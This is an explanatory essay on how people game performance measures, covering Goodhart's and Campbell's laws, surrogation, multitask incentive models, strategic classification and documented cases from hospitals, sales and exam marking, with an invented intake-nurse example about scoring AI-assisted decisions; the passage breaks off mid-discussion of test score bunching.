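# How people game the measures they are judged by, and how to score AI-assisted decisions independently

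## Decisions, outcomes and the measures that stand in for them

Performance measurement means judging people's work by recorded numbers, such as a school's exam results, the share of crimes a police force solves, or the number of hospital patients who return soon after going home. These numbers let an organisation compare people whose work nobody can watch in full. But people who know which number counts may change what they do, what they record and which cases they take on. The number can then improve while the result it stands for stays the same or gets worse. Scholars have described this pattern since at least the 1950s, when economists studied output targets in Soviet factories. A plant with a target in tonnes would make its heaviest goods, whether or not anyone needed them.

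An AI adviser gives more people a stake in how decisions are scored. A hospital or bank that buys a tool to advise its staff wants to know whether they make better decisions with it, and the answer depends on a score. The staff, the manager who chose the tool and the company that sells it may each have reasons to prefer one score over another.

### The decision loop

A decision loop is a cycle in which a person decides, a result follows, somebody scores the result, and the score affects the person's next decision. That effect may come through pay or promotion, or only through a monthly report that colleagues also read. People learn from the score, which may not match the result closely.

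The outcome of a decision is what happens afterwards that matters to the people the decision is for. The measure is the recorded number used in place of the outcome to judge the decision-maker.

An invented example shows the gap. An intake nurse sees 1,000 patients a month. For each one an AI system reads the notes and recommends either admission or home, and the nurse looks at the recommendation and then decides. That makes each choice an AI-assisted decision, meaning a decision by a person who has seen advice or a prediction from an AI system. In an ordinary month the nurse admits 300 patients and sends 700 home, and 35 of those 700 come back within seven days, a return rate of 5%. The outcome is whether the sick got hospital care in time and the rest got home safely. No single entry in the hospital's files holds that, so the hospital considers four measures, and every one of them can move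 without any gain in care:

- The nurse's own rating of the tool can rise because the manager who bought it will read the answer, and fall after a week of slow log-ins.
- Agreement with the AI can rise because the nurse accepts recommendations unread, and fall because the nurse has begun to catch the tool's mistakes.
- Speed can rise because the nurse asks fewer questions, and fall because a flu season brings in frailer patients.
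- Returns within seven days can fall because patients go to a different hospital the second time, and rise because the nurse has started telling people plainly to come back if they feel worse.

The nurse's rating is a self-report, in which the person whose decision or tool is being judged describes the result. Agreement and speed describe how the nurse works. Only the return count records something that happened to patients, so it is the best of the four measures, but it would still penalise a nurse for giving good safety advice.

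### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two remarks from the 1970s, now called laws, describe what happens to a number once somebody relies on it. The better known is about money and comes from Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. Central banks could not control inflation directly, so in the early 1970s they began to set targets for the quantity of money in the economy. Of the several ways to count money, each country tended to pick the one that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the British experience troublesome and at times unhappy.

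Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The remark is about a relationship between two quantities and doesn't imply that anyone is cheating. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains it with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April may predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. The correlation is real, but it holds only while nobody has a reason to act differently. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

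British firms and banks had legal ways around lending and liquidity controls, as Goodhart (2014) recalls in *Competition and Credit Control*. In the 1960s the authorities set ceilings on bank lending, but many firms had overdraft agreements they could draw on whenever they liked. Firms that expected tighter controls borrowed early, so the threat of a limit increased lending. Banks also had to hold a minimum share of liquid assets, which can quickly be turned into cash, but they could create more of these assets by adjusting their interest rates so that customers borrowed in a different form.

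In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without attribution, Goodhart describes the law as a humorous remark based on "just some limited empirical observation". He says much the same in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*. He had observed that the breakdowns looked worst in the very measures that governments had chosen as targets, which the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would not by themselves explain. Chance may explain part of this pattern. If a government picks whichever measure has fitted best so far, some of that good fit will have been luck and will not last, whether or not the measure becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) accordingly separates several distinct failures that share the name.

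The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is similar to the law but more careful. It holds that statistics gathered under one policy cannot predict the effects of another if people's behaviour changes with the policy. Steele finds it less pessimistic than the law because a forecaster can build people's likely reactions into the model. Anyone designing a measure can likewise ask beforehand what a sensible person would do on learning that they will be judged by it.

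Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to the problem through the evaluation of social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark. Jeffery Rodamar, a historian of the two men's laws, has traced earlier formulations to 1969. According to Campbell's law, the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

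Campbell used police clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that a force solves, as an example of both. Officers under pressure could distort the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Campbell also cited the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. In those cases, the pursuit of a higher clearance rate changed the sentences people received.

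Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His most interesting example compared votes with census returns in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs and money, so people had long tried to corrupt them, whereas until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. On this view, how far a number can be trusted depends heavily on what people stand to gain or lose by it, and a measure that was reliable in a trial without consequences may not stay reliable once it has them.

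The best-known wording comes from neither Goodhart nor Campbell. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, restated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took this up in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. With exam results in mind, she wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version is easy to remember and repeat, but it omits Goodhart's "tend to" and the second half of Campbell's law, the damage to the work itself.

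### Gaming and improvement

Raising a measure counts as improvement if it is done by improving the outcome, and as gaming if the outcome does not improve. Neither definition depends on motive. This matters because motives are hard to establish and often sympathetic. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes academics who manage their publication lists and teaching scores to suit the promotion system, and notes that some of this is a defensive effort to survive in a demanding job.

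It can be hard to tell the two apart. In an experiment in Texarkana in the United States, a school programme paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to some of its items. The contractors argued that they had delivered the agreed goal, which was a higher score on that test. Most observers were scandalised, but Campbell noted that people still disagreed about tutoring pupils on similar items from other tests, which might teach them something. The only way to settle such a case is to check the outcome by some means other than the disputed measure.

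### Four points at which a score can be distorted

A score can go wrong at four points: which cases the person takes, what the person does with them, what somebody writes down, and who grades the result. Economists have a formal model of the part that concerns effort, and there are recorded examples of all four from schools, hospitals and sales teams. Invented figures for the intake nurse can show how each would change the seven-day return rate.

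| Point of change | What happens in the month | Returns among patients sent home | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary month | 35 of 700 | 5.0% |
| Which cases | The nurse steers 60 frail patients to a colleague; the nurse would have sent 40 of them home, and 8 would have returned | 27 of 660 | 4.1% |
| What the nurse does | The nurse admits 50 extra patients who do not need a bed; 10 of them would have come back with minor complaints | 25 of 650 | 3.8% |
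| What goes in the record | The nurse enters 7 returns as planned reviews | 28 of 700 | 4.0% |
| Who grades | A reviewer on the supplier's payroll rules that 14 returns had nothing to do with the first visit | 21 of 700 | 3.0% |
| Real improvement | The nurse admits 10 patients who would otherwise have come back seriously ill, and safely sends home 10 who did not need a bed | 25 of 700 | 3.6% |

The last column alone doesn't show in which month patients did better. Suppose the 10 returning patients among the 50 extra admissions would have come back with a dangerous infection instead of a minor complaint. The rate would still be 3.8%, but admission would now have been better for those 10 people, though the other 40 would have filled beds unnecessarily. The nurse may not know which case it was, because no one can observe how an admitted patient would have fared at home. Statisticians use the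 term "selective labels" for cases like this, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

The assessor is the person, instrument or system that records or grades the outcome. Human assessors and those who employ them have reasons to distort a score, as do the people being judged. Goodhart noted in his account of his law that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may not intervene when they notice somebody manipulating the result. A manager who persuaded the hospital to buy the AI system is in much the same position when the return rate drops.

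Independent scoring means scoring from records that neither the decision-maker nor the AI adviser produces, selects or pays for. In the nurse's case, a regional register of hospital visits might work. It would show the seven returns, correctly labelled, and the eight frail patients coming back after seeing the colleague. Campbell had already seen the value of independent scoring in Texarkana, where an outside evaluator discovered that students were being taught the test answers. Independence has much less effect on what the nurse does with each patient. Even an accurate register would show fewer returns after 50 needless admissions, so the hospital would also have to count admissions and find out what happened to the admitted patients.

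### Surrogation

A nurse who relabels a return knows that the patient came back, but people who don't intend to deceive anyone can also be misled by a measure. Surrogation is the habit of treating the measure as if it were the goal. For example, a manager whose task is to make customers happier comes to think that the survey score is customer satisfaction. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who coined the term, attribute it to a common mental shortcut in which people answer an easy question in place of a hard one. This happens when the goal is hard to assess, the measure is readily available, and the person does not consciously reject the swap. A hospital may need weeks to find out whether a patient got the right care, but its dashboard shows the agreement rate every morning.

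Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers favoured the choice that maximised a measure even when that choice worked against the strategy behind the measure. Tying pay to the measure strengthened this tendency, though less so when pay depended on several measures of the same strategy instead of one. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed that pay, and even when they changed it so that chasing the measure lost the managers money, which is hard to explain by greed alone. In a later study, Tayler and other colleagues found surrogation in managers who had only seen a measure, even after they were told it counted no more than the others towards their pay. A hospital that displays the agreement rate "for information only" may therefore still be shaping its nurses' idea of good triage.

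Gaming can also turn into surrogation. Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher, found that people paid on a single measure first distorted their decisions to improve it, then came to believe it was more closely tied to the goal than it was, possibly because this eased the discomfort of acting against their earlier beliefs. When Bentley let people explain their decisions in words, they distorted them less and surrogated less. A nurse who accepts recommendations to keep the agreement rate up might similarly come to believe, after some months, that careful nurses agree with the tool. The nurse would say so sincerely in a survey, so a check designed to catch lies would not detect the problem.

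Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 executives and mid-level managers and found that senior management deliberately designed dashboards to encourage surrogation, so that staff would treat the measures as the strategy. Managers who believed that the dashboard matched the strategy also believed that it improved their performance. It may have, where the measures were well chosen, but the managers were reporting their own perceptions, and someone who has come to equate the dashboard with the goal is less likely to notice when the two diverge.

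## How effort moves toward what is measured

If a hospital pays the intake nurse a bonus for a low return rate, the nurse can spend time examining patients more carefully or relabelling returns as planned reviews, and either will lower the recorded rate. Economists study such choices with multitask models, in which an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them, or only their combined effect. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard model. In a related model by the economist George Baker (1992), workers know more than their employer about each situation and put effort where it raises the measure most easily, which may not be where it does the most good.

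### The multitask model

A simplified version of these models needs only a little algebra. The nurse puts an amount of effort a₁ into careful examination and a₂ into relabelling, and the pair of numbers is written a. Two more pairs describe what the effort does:

- The true value to patients is v·a, which is short for v₁a₁ + v₂a₂. Here v₁ and v₂ are the good that one unit of each task does.
- The measure is m·a, or m₁a₁ + m₂a₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the points that one unit of each task adds to the nurse's score.

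Effort costs the nurse |a|²/2, which is half of a₁² + a₂², so each extra unit of a task is more tiring than the last. The hospital pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of β for every point on the measure. One more unit of examination earns the nurse βm₁ and costs a₁, so the nurse adds effort until the two are equal. The same goes for relabelling, which gives

a = βm

The true value v does not appear in this equation, so a nurse who responds only to pay divides effort according to how much each task adds to the score, regardless of how the task affects patients.

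The hospital then has to choose β. A reasonable aim is the largest surplus, meaning true value minus the cost of effort. (The fixed salary only settles how the hospital and the nurse share it.) Putting a = βm into that definition gives

surplus = β(v·m) − β²|m|²/2

This rises with β at first and then falls. It peaks at

β = v·m / |m|²

where the surplus is (v·m)²/(2|m|²). If v and m are arrows on a page with an angle θ between them, then v·m equals |v||m|cos θ, and the best surplus becomes

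½|v|²cos²θ

If the hospital could choose the nurse's effort directly, it would set a = v and gain ½|v|². The best bonus therefore achieves cos²θ of the possible gain, which is all of it when the measure points in the same direction as the true value, half when they are 45 degrees apart and none at 90 degrees. Doubling every score makes no difference, because the hospital can halve the bonus rate.

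Suppose relabelling does nothing for patients but counts as much as examination in the score, so v = (1,0) and m = (1,1). Relabelling is then pure gaming, and the angle between v and m is 45 degrees.

| Bonus rate β | Effort on each task | Measure | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
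| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

The best bonus rate is 0.5. At that rate the measure is 1.0, but the true value is only 0.5. The surplus is 0.25, and it could be 0.5 if the nurse did no relabelling. A hospital that looked only at the measure would want to keep raising the bonus. Patients would continue to benefit, but at a rate of 1 the effort wasted on relabelling would use up the whole gain.

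Gaming can also harm patients directly, as needless admissions might. If a unit of the second task did as much harm as a unit of the first did good, v would be (1,−1), the angle would be 90 degrees, and the best bonus would be zero.

A measure can also be unreliable without being distorted. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion (θ in the simplified model) and its risk. Risk is the part of the score that depends on luck, such as a flu season. It makes a large bonus expensive, because people who dislike uncertain pay want compensation for it, but it does not direct their effort to the wrong task. Averaging the nurse's score over a year instead of a month would reduce the effect of luck but would not change the reward for relabelling.

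### When tasks compete for attention

In the simplified version, effort on one task doesn't make the other harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom were mainly interested in jobs where it does, because both tasks draw on the same limited attention. Their leading example is a teacher who can teach either the basic skills that tests measure or unmeasured qualities like curiosity and creative thinking. With a bonus for test results, the teacher gives up potential bonus money by spending time on anything else. The best bonus is therefore smaller when the unmeasured work is more valuable and when the two kinds of teaching compete more. It can be zero even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

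Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme case of this, in which a builder is remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing if the builder neglects these entirely. Any bonus for punctuality makes the builder attend only to punctuality. With a fixed wage, the builder is still willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the owner can ask for a sensible mixture. The fixed wage is therefore better than a bonus, even if the builder is not averse to risk.

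In the model, an employer can also remedy this without changing the measure, by putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with a fixed wage. Some patterns in business are consistent with the model, though other explanations may fit them too. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a strong bonus would lead an employed manager to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that somebody else owns.

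### What a threshold adds

Many schemes reward an extra point only if it takes a person over a threshold. Suppose a hospital gives £300 to every nurse who scores at least 80 in a quality audit, and nurses value the effort of gaining each extra point at £50. A nurse on 77 will put in £150 worth of effort to win £300. A nurse on 70 would need to put in £500 worth and so does nothing, and a nurse on 85 has no reason to change. Nurses who would have scored between 75 and 79 all score exactly 80 instead, which leaves that range empty. This clustering on the rewarded side of the threshold is called bunching, and investigators have found it in real records.

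Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove a general form of this result for scores that combine several features. The people who move are those close enough to the threshold for the reward to justify the effort. They change whichever feature raises their score with the least effort, and they stop at the threshold. Bunching is therefore good evidence that people are responding to the threshold, but it does not show how they reached it. The nurses who scored 80 may have examined patients more carefully or filled in the audit forms more generously.

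One defence against gaming is to raise the pass mark. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which people are qualified at 50 points but the judge announces a pass mark of 52. If gaming can add at most two points, all the qualified people can reach 52 and nobody else can, so the judge makes no mistakes. But people on 50 and 51 now have to game to get the pass they deserve. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) examines this burden and points out that gaming can be easier for one group than for another. The higher pass mark may then shut out qualified people who can't gain the points they need.

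### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have studied the same problem since the 2010s under the name strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two groups, such as accept and reject. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant may then change some of his features, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes his features only if the cost is less than 2. The Jury wants to classify him by his original features.

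Hardt and colleagues give an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. They argue that secrecy is a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. They ask instead how accurate a published rule can be when everyone responds to it. The answer depends on the cost of changing one's features. When that cost is roughly the price of the new state minus the price of the old one, as with books, an efficient procedure gets very close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they show that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the first kind of cost a "strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement".

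Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of how hard it was for spammers to game the classifier were wrong. The model suits spam because a spammer who rewords a review is still a spammer. It doesn't account for people who improve by responding to a score, as a nurse might by changing how they work.

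### The causal account of gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses cause and effect to distinguish improvement from gaming. If a software company favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects (programs that anyone may help write), applicants respond by contributing more. This is improvement if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions raise an applicant's score without raising their skill. The company's past records could look the same in both cases.

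Under their formal definition, a rule encourages improvement if the average outcome is higher after people respond to it than before. Otherwise, it encourages gaming. Because the definition uses an average, a rule could count as encouraging improvement even if most people gamed it and a few improved a great deal.

A measure can be good without recording a cause of the outcome, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. Suppose training raises skill and skill raises a test score. Changing the score directly does nothing for skill, because the score is an effect of skill. A rule based only on the score can still encourage training if training and test preparation together take less effort than test preparation alone to reach the same score. Returns to hospital are also an effect of care. A bonus for a low return rate can improve care if better care is the easiest way to lower the rate,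 so the hospital needs to know how much effort each alternative would take its nurses.

The paper's central result is that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as finding which features cause which. A hospital cannot avoid this difficulty by fitting a more accurate model to old data, because that model would still be open to the Lucas critique.

### Models in which people can both game and improve

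Later models let the same person either game the measure or improve. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank whose loan applicants can take a money-management course or merely rearrange their spending across credit cards. If the course is the easier way to gain points, the bank can use the true standard as its rule. If rearranging cards is easier, the bank can raise its threshold enough to offset the gaming, but it then gives up the chance to turn some poor borrowers into good ones.

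A higher threshold can also encourage improvement. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) assume that improvement takes more effort than manipulation but tends to raise a score further. Someone just below the threshold may manipulate their score, whereas someone further away may be able to reach it only by improving. A firm that expects these responses sets a stricter threshold than one that does not, and more people improve as a result. This result depends on the assumption that improvement raises scores further. If manipulation raised them as much, a higher threshold would not have this effect.

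Shrivastava and colleagues find that the best threshold lies between the one for people who never respond to the measure and the one for people who only game it. They do not need to label features as causes or non-causes, but they assume that a person who reaches a score is as likely to be qualified as people who already had it. In the example of the attic full of books, that assumption would mean that unread books help the child.

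A designer who doesn't know which features matter may be able to learn this from how people respond. In *Gaming Helps!*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university that finds both school grades and the make of the parents' car useful for predicting success. If it gives weight to cars, families will rent expensive ones for the visit day, which will make the prediction worse and lead the university to drop cars from its formula. Giving weight to grades will make applicants study harder and do better at university. The method requires the designer to see everyone's true result, but a real university sees results only for the students it admits. The method also assumes that applicants don't cheat, because forged grades would make grades look useless for prediction too.

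These models make different demands on the designer, and a hospital could meet few of them in full.

| Model | What people can do | What the designer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Holmstrom and Milgrom | Divide effort among tasks | The value and cost of each task and its effect on the measure, but not the effort itself |
| Hardt and colleagues | Game only | The cost of changing features, and past cases with their true classification |
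| Miller and colleagues | Game or improve | Past data and costs, but not what causes what |
| Ahmadi and colleagues (linear version) | Game or improve | Which features are open to gaming, and the cost of changing each |
| Alhanouti and Naghizadeh | Game, improve or do nothing | The cost of each action and how far it tends to raise scores |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Make changes that may also improve the outcome | The costs, and an estimated link between features and outcomes that stays the same |
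| Bechavod and colleagues | Game or improve, without deceit | At first, neither which features matter nor what people's costs are, but true results arrive after each round |

### Muddled information

Gaming is harder to correct for when people differ in how well they do it. If every nurse inflated their score by five points, the hospital could subtract five and still know who was best. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives each person two hidden characteristics, a natural action and a gaming ability. The natural action is what the person would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it. Gaming ability determines how easily the person can raise the action above its natural level. An observer sees only the final action and cannot tell how much of it comes from each.

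They show that higher stakes make the action reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. For example, suppose each nurse adds β times their gaming ability to their natural score, where β is the bonus rate, and that gaming ability and natural scores vary equally and independently across nurses. With no bonus, all the variation in scores reflects natural differences. At a bonus rate of 1, half of it does, and at 2, only a fifth. The top-scoring nurse is then more likely to have exceptional gaming ability than an exceptional natural score.

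Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If the hospital passed its nurses' scores to other employers, each nurse would gain more from a high score, and the hospital would learn less from the scores. One response is to design the scoring scheme to give less weight to data that people can easily game.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

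A measure can also fail when nobody changes their behavior in response to it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, and two of them require only that someone select for high scores.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so the highest scores tend to include lucky errors. Suppose a hospital tries ten AI tools for a month and buys the one with the largest measured gain. If chance accounts for half the variation between tools, a tool that scored four points above average will, on average, prove to be two points above it. The hospital should have expected this drop even though nobody cheated. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range no longer holds outside it. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed accurately in normal weather may read too low in a storm.

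The causal variant arises when the person in charge intervenes and breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a government restricts sales of wedding rings to slow population growth. Only the adversarial variant requires other people with goals of their own, who can cause any of the other three failures on purpose or make them worse. The multitask model and strategic classification both fall under the adversarial variant. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect" when the incentive itself creates the problem. The term comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

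One critic of these categories, in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, finds the adversarial variant too broad to be very useful and doubts that Goodhart had anything like the regressional one in mind. The distinction between the two still matters for choosing a remedy. More data would help the hospital pick the right tool, but it would not stop a nurse from relabelling returns. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from statistical failures depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. When extreme gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal, even if nobody behaves strategically.

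### Limits of the models

The models assume that people know the rule and respond to it as well as possible, but real people often don't. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* discusses some researchers who therefore consider rules too strict if they are designed for people who game them perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker also chooses a level of effort only once, which fits commission over a month or a year better than a career in which people learn new tricks and change jobs.

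In the simplified model, a nurse without a bonus does no work, which is a more serious weakness. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed instead that people enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it. Many nurses also care about their patients. Suppose the nurse puts half a unit of effort into careful examination for that reason, on top of any effort that the bonus produces. With no bonus, the surplus is 0.375 (not counting the nurse's satisfaction from helping), already more than the 0.25 that the best bonus achieved with an indifferent nurse. The best bonus rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. At that rate the measured score is again 1.0, but the true value is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the same score can reflect quite different care.

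This calculation treats the nurse's concern for patients as fixed. If the bonus made the nurse see examinations as something to do for money, and the extra half unit disappeared, a rate of 0.25 would leave a surplus of only 0.19, and the hospital would have done better to pay no bonus.

Professional norms affect the other task, relabelling returns. In the model, a large enough bonus will always lead to more of it. Many nurses would refuse to falsify a record for any bonus, and a strong norm against it can make a measure much safer than the model predicts. But scruples vary between people and wards, and a nurse who refuses to relabel returns will score worse than an equally good colleague who does it.

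## Forms of gaming found in schools, hospitals and sales

People who game a measure seldom admit it, so economists usually estimate what the records would look like without gaming and compare that with the actual records. They have done this for at least five practices: choosing easy cases, changing when results are counted, reclassifying cases, altering results slightly to pass a threshold, and fabricating results. How much gaming they can find depends largely on what they can compare the records with.

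### Choosing cases

Surgeons judged on patient deaths can lower their death rates by declining the patients most likely to die. In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. These report cards adjusted for how ill the patients were, but only as far as the clinical records showed. The records might list two patients as diabetic when the surgeon could see that one was much sicker.

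In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Several studies of New York found that fewer patients were dying after surgery and concluded that care had improved dramatically, but they covered only the patients who had the operation.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, also looked at patients who might have needed bypass surgery but did not get it. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, for about 1.8 million heart attack patients between 1987 and 1994. Surgeons can decline most bypass operations because they are elective, but hospitals cannot easily turn away someone having a heart attack. The researchers compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania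 after the report cards with the changes in other states over the same years. They judged how ill patients had been beforehand by the total hospitals had spent on them in the previous year.

Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two report-card states and barely changed among bypass patients elsewhere. Among heart attack patients, it rose by 8% or 9% in both groups of states. Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were therefore healthier in 1994 than in 1990, although heart patients there in general were not. Case selection usually produces this kind of gap between the people treated and the people who could have been treated.

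The choice of patients to study also changes the verdict on the report cards, as the estimated effects within a year of treatment show:

| Change due to report cards, in percentage points | Bypass patients only | All heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | −1.17 | +0.45 (weak evidence) |
| Readmissions with heart failure | +0.14 (no clear change) | +0.50 |
| Readmissions with another heart attack | −0.10 (weak evidence) | +0.02 (no clear change) |

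Anyone who saw only the first column would conclude that the report cards saved lives. The harm in the second column fell mainly on sicker patients, those who had been in hospital the year before. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more than that of healthier patients, against an overall rate of 9.4%. Healthier patients received more bypass operations but gained little from them.

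The report cards also did some good. Severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which suggests the information helped match hard cases with skilled providers. Dranove and colleagues caution that they measured at most the first four years, and that surgeons may have improved their skills later. They suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation. California and Wisconsin reported by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence of selection there, though those schemes used cruder data and may have put less pressure on doctors.

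### Shifting the timing

Salespeople can often influence which quarter a sale counts towards. Many firms pay a commission rate that rises as sales add up within a quarter and drops back when the next quarter starts. Suppose a software firm pays 2% on the first £1 million and 10% on anything beyond it. A seller who has already reached £1 million in late March is negotiating a £200,000 contract. The commission will be £20,000 if the customer signs in March but only £4,000 in April. The seller can offer a 10% discount for signing now and still earn £18,000, while the firm loses £20,000 on a sale it would have made anyway.

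This behaviour produces a bulge of sales before the deadline and a dip afterwards. Manufacturing firms show the pattern over their fiscal years, with sales highest at the end and lowest at the beginning, on top of ordinary seasonal variation. But a bulge could also mean that sellers work harder as a deadline approaches and win customers the firm would otherwise have lost. Prices and total sales over both periods help to distinguish the two explanations, since moving a sale from April to March adds nothing to the total.

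*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) examined prices at a leading business software vendor that used an accelerating commission scheme. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal, and this mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. A deliberate policy of charging some customers less did not explain the lower prices. The sales were real, so an audit that only checked whether each contract existed would not have detected the problem.

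An intake nurse judged by a seven-day return rate has a similar opportunity. If the nurse asks patients to come back for a check on the eighth day, their visits will not count. The hospital could look for a jump in returns just after the seventh day, or count returns over 14 days as well.

### Reclassifying

Reclassifying means recording a case in a different category. The best-studied version in medicine is upcoding, recording a more serious or better-paid diagnosis. Medicare pays American hospitals a set price for each admission, depending on the diagnosis group. Many conditions have two groups, with a higher price for complicated cases. Until 1988, patients aged 70 or over went into the higher-priced group automatically. Medicare then dropped the age rule, so only complications counted, and the gap between the two prices widened.

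The economist Leemore Dafny compared conditions for which the gap in payment between patients with and without complications widened by different amounts. Hospitals recorded larger increases in complications where the gap had widened more, although there was no medical reason for complications to rise more in those conditions. For-profit hospitals responded especially strongly. Dafny estimated the extra payments at $330–425 million a year and found little evidence that hospitals treated these patients more intensively.

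Some of the new codes were probably accurate, because staff may previously have left real complications out of the record. Adding them would make the records more complete without making the patients healthier. Reading individual files may therefore not settle how much upcoding has taken place, because a reviewer may find each code defensible.

Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton measured upcoding without knowing any patient's true condition. Medicare pays private insurers more for people with more recorded illness, whereas in traditional Medicare the diagnosis does not affect most payments to providers. When some residents of a county switch to private insurance, the county does not become sicker, so its average recorded illness should stay the same. Geruso and Layton found that the average rose, and estimated that private plans gave people risk scores 6–16% higher than the same people would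 have had in traditional Medicare.

Upcoding can also defeat the adjustments meant to make comparisons fair. If a surgeon's records list more illnesses per patient, the adjustment model will predict more deaths, and the surgeon will look better with the same number of actual deaths.

### Nudging results over a line

New York's high school students must pass the Regents Examinations to graduate. Scores run from 0 to 100, and during the 2000s the important pass marks were 55 and 65. Until the early 2010s, teachers at the student's own school marked the papers, including essays and other answers that called for judgement. State rules required them to mark maths and science papers a second time if the score fell between 60 and 64.

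Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, used a bunching test on 1.6 million of these exams from 2004 to 2010. They counted the papers at each score and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the scores that teachers might have changed. The curve then gave an estimate of how many papers would have received each of those scores without manipulation. Measured against that curve, the number of manipulated papers is roughly

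½ × (shortage below the line + surplus at or just above it)

Suppose the curve predicts 100 papers at every score from 60 to 65, but the records contain 60 papers at each score from 60 to 64 and 300 at 65. The shortage below 65 and the surplus at 65 are both 200 papers, so teachers probably raised about 200 papers to 65. The two figures should roughly match, as they did in New York, because each raised paper reduces the count at a lower score by one and increases the count at 65 by one.

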